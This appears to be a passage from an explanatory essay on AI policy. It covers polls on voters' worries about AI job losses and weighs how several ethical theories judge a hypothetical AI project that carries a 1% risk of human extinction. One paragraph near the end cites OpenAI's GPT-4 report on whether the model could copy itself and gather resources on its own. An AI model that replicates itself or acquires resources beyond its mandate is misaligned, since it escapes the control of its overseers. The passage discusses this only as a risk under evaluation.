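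Worry about jobs increases demand for government action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Reading a political statement about AI and automation destroying jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But none of the statements in the study made people more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

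Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment in which workers watched a language model do their most frequent core task. The workers became more supportive of AI regulation and automation taxes, but not of ordinary redistribution. That support could help a campaign to slow AI down. But a translator who supports regulation may have in mind rules that keep AI out of translation, which would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model.

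Other studies suggest that threats to people's own jobs have less influence. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people who read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it would arrive in 2060. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI did not differ between occupations but was higher among people who considered AI very risky. Worry about jobs may be common in every occupation, or support for regulation may come mostly from other fears.

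Campaign groups have compared the messages directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them act. Messages about jobs ranked highest and those about existential risk ranked lowest. But people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also only ranked messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked ones may still have persuaded some people.

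That test took place before the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026. Warnings from AI executives had persuaded liberals but not conservatives. The researchers then tried a message that began with current problems such as jobs, moved on to the break-in and ended with catastrophic risks. They found it much more persuasive with both groups, though focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would react.

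Participants in the first round supported specific safety measures, including government testing and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of likely voters also wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for such rules, and support for safety oversight in its poll ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

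Voters therefore seem more likely to support safety rules than to prioritize them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Worry about jobs could make AI a higher priority, but relying on it is risky for campaigners. If layoffs stay low, voters may decide that the warnings about both jobs and catastrophe were exaggerated. If a recession brings the layoffs Goldman expects, voters may settle for a law that protects their jobs but doesn't restrict the most dangerous systems.

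## What ethical theories say about risking lives for benefits

A law that protected jobs but did not restrict the most dangerous AI systems would be a poor choice if avoiding a catastrophe matters far more than avoiding layoffs. How much more it matters is partly a moral question, and the main ethical theories are easiest to compare by applying them to a single hypothetical case.

In a simplified example, a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people at once. Everyone is a worker who earns $50,000 a year and has 40 years left to live. If the project succeeds, ten in every eleven workers gain the equivalent of $10,000 a year for life, in higher pay and better medicine. The eleventh loses her occupation and $30,000 a year for life. The share of workers displaced comes from Goldman's forecast, but the assumed loss is harsher than most displaced workers suffer.

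### Cost–benefit analysis and compensation

An economist would start by adding up the money. The average gain across all eleven workers is about $6,400 a year, which is worth about $147,000 per person over 40 years at a 3% discount rate. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of death costs each person $100,000, so the economist would approve the project. She would still narrowly approve it at the $14.1 million that HHS puts on a life, but she would reject it above about $14.6 million. The HHS range goes up to $21.5 million.

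The project also passes the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on imported grain, which made bread cheaper but cost landlords part of their income. The government could have taxed the winners and repaid the landlords. Kaldor thought that whether it should do so was a political question that economists could not settle. In the invented case, each winner could pay $3,000 a year, which would repay the displaced worker in full and leave every winner $7,000 a year better off.

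But the displaced worker can't live on money that the winners could have paid her, and whether they really pay can decide the case. The economist's sum treats every dollar alike, although losing $30,000 out of $50,000 hurts much more than an extra $10,000 helps. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, a year of ordinary life is worth 6 units and a 1% risk of losing it costs 0.06. Without compensation, the project raises the average by only 0.015 units, so people should reject it. If the winners repay the displaced, the average gain is 0.11 units and people should accept. (With log utility, the project passes either way.)

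Full repayment may still be unfair. Robert Nozick points out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that paying somebody just enough to leave her no worse off gives the whole benefit of the exchange to the other side. If the displaced worker had been free to refuse, she could have bargained for some of the $70,000 a year that remains after the winners repay her loss. Nozick adds that the best way to find out what she would have accepted is to negotiate with her.

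People can be compensated for a risk of death only in advance. Many would accept $100,000 for a 1% risk of dying, but no payment can make up for the death itself. As the power plant example suggested, two risks with the same number of expected deaths also need not be equally bad. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, says there can be moral reasons to treat a 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die differently from a 1-in-10 chance that ten people die.

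The strongest objection to cost–benefit analysis is that it lets an analyst approve almost any harm to one person if enough others gain a little. Critics quoted in *So severe and close restraint* say that a policy approved this way cannot be justified to everyone it affects, and that it ignores the separateness of persons. A worker displaced by AI does not experience the winners' gains, so even large gains do not make up for her loss.

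Extinction strains the method in further ways, which Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed in his Giblin Lecture in May 2026. In the text of the lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), social welfare is

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

Here E is the expected value, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c_t) is the utility of consumption at time t. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a war or a depression, consumption falls and later recovers, but after extinction S_t stays at 0, so nothing later can make up for the loss.

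Leigh also notes that insurers can price house fires because they know that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction. Ordinary discounting is also a problem, because at 5% a year, one life today counts for more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, which few people would accept.

Leigh would still use cost–benefit analysis, because without it people would have no orderly way to judge how much extinction would destroy. He wants governments to ask how a new technology would affect both output and the yearly risk of extinction. This is sensible, since an official who refuses to put a number on extinction may end up treating it as zero. But people can also place too much confidence in a number. For example, Leigh repeats Jones's estimate that people should spend more than 8% of GDP on reducing the risk from AI, but that estimate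 seems to rest on a mistake in the units.

### People who do not exist yet

Utilitarians judge an action by the total wellbeing it is expected to produce. On the *total view*, this includes the wellbeing of everyone who might live in the future, so the 1% risk outweighs everything else in the case.

In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support vast numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would.

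If civilisation could last a billion years at a roughly steady level, a 1% chance of losing it all is as bad as losing 1% of it for certain, which is ten million years. By the same arithmetic, reducing the project's risk from 1% to 0.999% would justify waiting 10,000 years.

Job losses and economic gains hardly affect this calculation. Even with Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the present population. A utilitarian of this kind would postpone the project for as long as waiting made it safer.

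She would change her mind if the project removed more danger than it created. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century. A project that halved that risk would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk while adding one of its own. It also matters whether total welfare is positive or negative. Leigh mentions an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy life, in which case human survival might matter partly because later generations could help them.

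The main objection to the total view is how much it could demand of people alive today. If reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, it would seem to be worth ten million years of poverty too. Very small probabilities can also dominate every decision, since a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives amounts to ten million expected deaths.

Someone with a person-affecting view avoids these conclusions, because on that view extinction is terrible for the eight billion people who die but does not harm those who are never born. In the invented case, a 1% risk shortens the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left by about five months, so the project is worth the risk if its medicine adds more than that. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who holds this view has more reason to hurry, and his 2026 paper develops the point. If the project brings only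 money, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.8%, assuming a γ of 2 and full compensation.

People with a person-affecting view have trouble explaining what is wrong with ruining the distant future. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that a major policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. People born after two centuries of reckless policy might inherit a miserable world, but they couldn't say that a better policy would have helped them, because different people would have existed instead. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value, since citizens talk of being good ancestors and parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren.

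### Priority to the worse off

Parfit also described *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarians, prioritarians do not think the gap between rich and poor matters in itself.

On this view, the displaced worker's loss weighs heavily because she falls to $20,000 a year while the winners rise to $60,000. The ten winners gain $100,000 in total and she loses $30,000, so even with no risk of death, the project would fail if each dollar she lost counted for more than 3.3 times as much as each dollar they gained. With a γ of 2, each dollar she loses already counts for three times as much, because money does more for people who have less of it. A prioritarian adds further weight because she is worse off, and would probably reject the project as it stands.

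Different facts about who is worst off would reverse this verdict. Suppose that some people have a disease that kills them at 30 and that the project would soon cure it. They are worse off than a displaced worker who lives to 80 on a low income, so giving priority to the worst off would favour speed. Very poor people would have a similar claim if the gains reached them. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, raises the related question of whether spending on existential risk is fair to today's poor. But a catastrophe would also kill every young child, and those children would have had the shortest lives of all, so a prioritarian can't assume that the worst off would prefer to take the risk.

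Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018) argue in *Equality versus Priority* that egalitarian views respect the unity of one person's life and the separateness of different people better than prioritarian views do. Suppose a patient's choice of treatment affects nobody else. One treatment is certain to leave her moderately disabled, while the other will probably cure her but may leave her worse off than the first would. If the second is better for her on average, a doctor who cares only about her should recommend it. A prioritarian doctor would give extra weight to the outcome in which she does badly, and so might recommend the first against her interests.

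### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed *contractualism* as an alternative to adding up benefits. In 1998 he argued that an action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle because of what it does to them individually, but they cannot combine many small complaints into a large one. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* cites Scanlon's best-known example, in which a worker in a television studio has fallen onto electric cables and is in agony. Turning off the power would make billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Contractualists say the power should be turned off however many people are watching.

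In the invented case, the displaced worker's loss of $30,000 a year is larger than the $10,000 any one winner would miss out on without the project. It makes no difference that there are ten times as many winners. But contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before the project starts (*ex ante*) or what eventually happens to them (*ex post*).

Johann Frick defends the first approach with an example analysed in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child can expect 9.99 from the second vaccine and 8 from the first. A doctor thinking only of any one child would choose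 the second vaccine, so the doctor can justify that choice to each of them, even though about 1,000 will die.

By this reasoning, an average worker should accept the project. She has a one-in-eleven chance of displacement, and her expected gain outweighs the 1% risk of death if a life is valued at $10 million. But people in exposed occupations know they are more likely to be displaced. Anyone with more than about a 14% chance of displacement can expect to lose overall, so a translator with a 50% chance could reasonably object. Frick's approach supports the project only if nobody can tell in advance who is likely to lose, or if the winners promise to compensate the losers.

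Rüger thinks such ignorance should not matter so much. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You choose whether the villain shoots the one hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die, or shoots at the other 25 behind thick glass, who will survive with injuries that lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see the person behind the ordinary glass, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected wellbeing is slightly higher if the villain kills one person (9.6 against 9.5). Frick's approach then implies that you should let that person die. The same approach would make displacement easier to justify if the government had never found out whose jobs were at risk.

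Compensation raises a similar problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. An airline could pay $500,000 to anyone it injures or pay everybody 50 cents in advance. Both offers have the same expected value, so someone who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer the first. Yet it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that he has already had his 50 cents. A cautious person would prefer the first offer, which acts as insurance, but Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger advance payment could persuade her to give it up. In the invented case, the equivalent choice is between paying every worker about $2,700 a year and paying $30,000 a year to those who lose their occupations.

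Scanlon originally judged principles by people's outcomes and later by their prospects. He had worried that people might agree beforehand to a rule randomly selecting a few of them for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that everybody would probably gain from the research, so nobody judging the rule only by their prospects would have a strong objection. Once the selection was made, the people chosen plainly would have one.

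Judging by outcomes protects the displaced worker much better. The winners must compensate her almost fully, or she can reject the project. Endörfer accepts that this approach is stricter about deaths, because nobody can compensate the dead. Critics say it would forbid air travel, since an aircraft will eventually kill someone on the ground. He replies that airlines should perhaps avoid flying over homes, and that some deadly practices remain acceptable. For example, ambulances may break traffic rules if doing so saves more lives than it takes. By the same reasoning, the invented project might be acceptable if its medicine could be expected to prevent more than 80 million early deaths.

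This version gives an awkward result for extinction. For Endörfer, a harm counts in full when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. A technology that killed 1% of people at random would certainly kill about 80 million, so he would forbid it. The invented project will probably kill nobody, and he allows contractualists to discount a harm that unlikely. They could then treat a small chance that everyone dies more leniently than the certain death of a few, which is hard to accept. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) discusses a version in which people never discount a harm for being unlikely. But then even a minute chance of extinction could be enough to rule out an action.

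Zameska also argues that contractualists owe a justification only to actual people. He compares shooting at somebody with a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Both acts have the same chance of killing someone, but only the shooting endangers a person who certainly exists, so a contractualist should destroy the box rather than shoot. The same reasoning suggests that people whom extinction would prevent from existing have no complaint, which puts contractualists much closer to the person-affecting view than to "Astronomical Waste".

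In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James describes the choice between these two versions as a dilemma. Judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects may amount to cost–benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

Contractualists on both sides can agree that developers must take care. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers allowing dangerous projects if the people responsible have taken enough precautions. Endörfer cites a more specific rule from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Under that rule, developers could not justify going ahead now if another year of safety work would halve the 1% risk and delay the benefits only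 slightly.

### Rights and the problem of paralysis

If people have strong individual rights, killing a person without her consent violates her rights, however much others gain. It is natural to think that exposing her to a 1% chance of death without her consent does so too. The eight billion people in the hypothetical case have not consented to that risk, so on this view the project is wrong.

Ordinary life constantly exposes people to risks they have not agreed to. A driver's brakes could fail, and a faulty kettle could burn down the flat next door. If people have a right against every such risk, nobody may drive or boil water. Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*, and it is the strongest objection to treating risks as violations of rights.

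The simplest solution is to set a threshold. People might have a right against a 1% risk of death but not against a one-in-a-million risk. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though, and risks that are each below it can add up to one well above it, as Häggström warned about repeated AI releases.

A society could also allow risks as long as the people who create them pay for the harm, but Nozick argues that this would not be enough. A man who hears that somebody received $2,000 for a broken arm might think it a good deal. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises the same $2,000, he will spend the month in fear. Most people who fear such an attack will never be attacked, so they will receive nothing. Nozick therefore thinks a society may prohibit acts that cause general fear, even when compensation is possible. When compensation is impossible, requiring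 it amounts to a ban, so a company could not risk human extinction under such a rule.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more promising answer. He presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, because the people it endangers also travel by road or rely on deliveries. The invented project fails it because the displaced worker faces the same 1% risk of death as everyone else and becomes poorer if the project succeeds. The project might qualify if the winners compensated her for her losses and gave her a share of the surplus, provided this left her better off after allowing for the risk.

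Consent could also make the risk acceptable. Häggström would accept democratic approval, but he reports Hansson's objection that informed consent requires a veto for each person, because anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A vote is better described as a fair way to settle a disagreement than as consent. That may be enough for roads and power stations, but it is less clearly enough when the losing side could die. A veto, however, would let one person deny a cure to everyone who is ill.

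### When nobody knows the probability

The example so far has assumed a risk of exactly 1%, but no one knows the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely. If the economist values each life at $10 million, she approves the project when the risk is below about 1.5% and rejects it when the risk is higher. If she can only estimate that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, she can't tell whether to approve it.

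Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says that probabilities are known only in textbook cases such as fair dice. When experts give an exact figure, other people still have to consider that the experts may be wrong. He also argues that people need more certainty when more is at stake. Someone who has checked a revolver may say she knows it is empty, but she can reasonably refuse to let another person point it at her head and pull the trigger. A possible danger can therefore justify action before there is enough evidence to treat it as established fact.

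One precautionary rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it to every decision would be absurd, because even crossing a road could end in death. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited it to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, the threat is realistic, and the options they reject have outcomes they cannot accept. They must also care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option secures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, also defends maximin in some cases of deep uncertainty, but wants people to consider what they give up by following it.

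People with comfortable incomes could meet Gardiner's conditions in the invented case, because they can live well without another $10,000 a year and cannot accept extinction. So if the 1% figure is only a guess, they should wait. Leigh adds that official estimates may be too low, because some of the gravest dangers may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and that people cannot learn from an extinction and try again.

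The first nuclear test, in July 1945, shows how hard precaution is to put into practice. Beforehand, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but Häggström quotes their report as calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model could probably not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but also called for more research. A strict precautionary rule would have delayed both the test and GPT-4, although the delay in 1945 would have come during a war.

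The strongest objection to precaution is that delay also leads to deaths. Sunstein had earlier argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction can also kill. Suppose the project's medicine would prevent 1% of the 62 million deaths that occur each year. A ten-year delay would then lead to about 6 million preventable deaths. If the true risk of extinction were 0.05%, going ahead would cause 4 million expected deaths, so waiting would do more harm than good even if it removed all the danger.

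Maximin can also fail to give an answer. If people wait, an engineered pandemic that the project could have stopped might kill everyone. Proceeding and waiting then have the same worst outcome, and people can choose between them only by judging probabilities. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when waiting is safe and the people who wait are already doing well. Gardiner's condition that people care little for the gain is not met by someone dying of a disease the project might cure.

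van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, notes that writers on acceptable risk have neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Someone who is unsure can look for changes that would improve the project on several views. Repaying the displaced helps on most of them, though it hardly matters on the total view. Lowering the 1% risk helps on all of them, but how much delay that is worth remains in dispute.

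| Approach | Verdict on the invented project | What would reverse it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit analysis | Build, narrowly | A value of life above about $14.6 million | Many small gains can outweigh a grave harm to one person |
| Total utilitarianism | Wait while waiting adds safety | The project removes more extinction risk than it adds | Living people may have to bear almost any cost |
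| Person-affecting view (γ of 2) | Build only if winners repay the displaced | Medical gains that add more than five months of life | It cannot easily explain what is wrong with ruining the distant future |
| Priority to the worse off | Do not build | Cures for people who would otherwise die young | It can override what is best for a single person |
| Contractualism, by prospects | Build if everyone has similar odds | Some workers know they are likely to lose | It is callous towards the actual losers |
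| Contractualism, by outcomes | Do not build without full compensation | Winners repay the displaced, and the project saves more lives than it risks | It may forbid air travel |
| Rights and consent | Do not build | Consent, or a fair system that benefits each person | It may forbid driving |
| Precaution | Wait if the 1% is a guess | Waiting is as dangerous as building | Delay has victims too |
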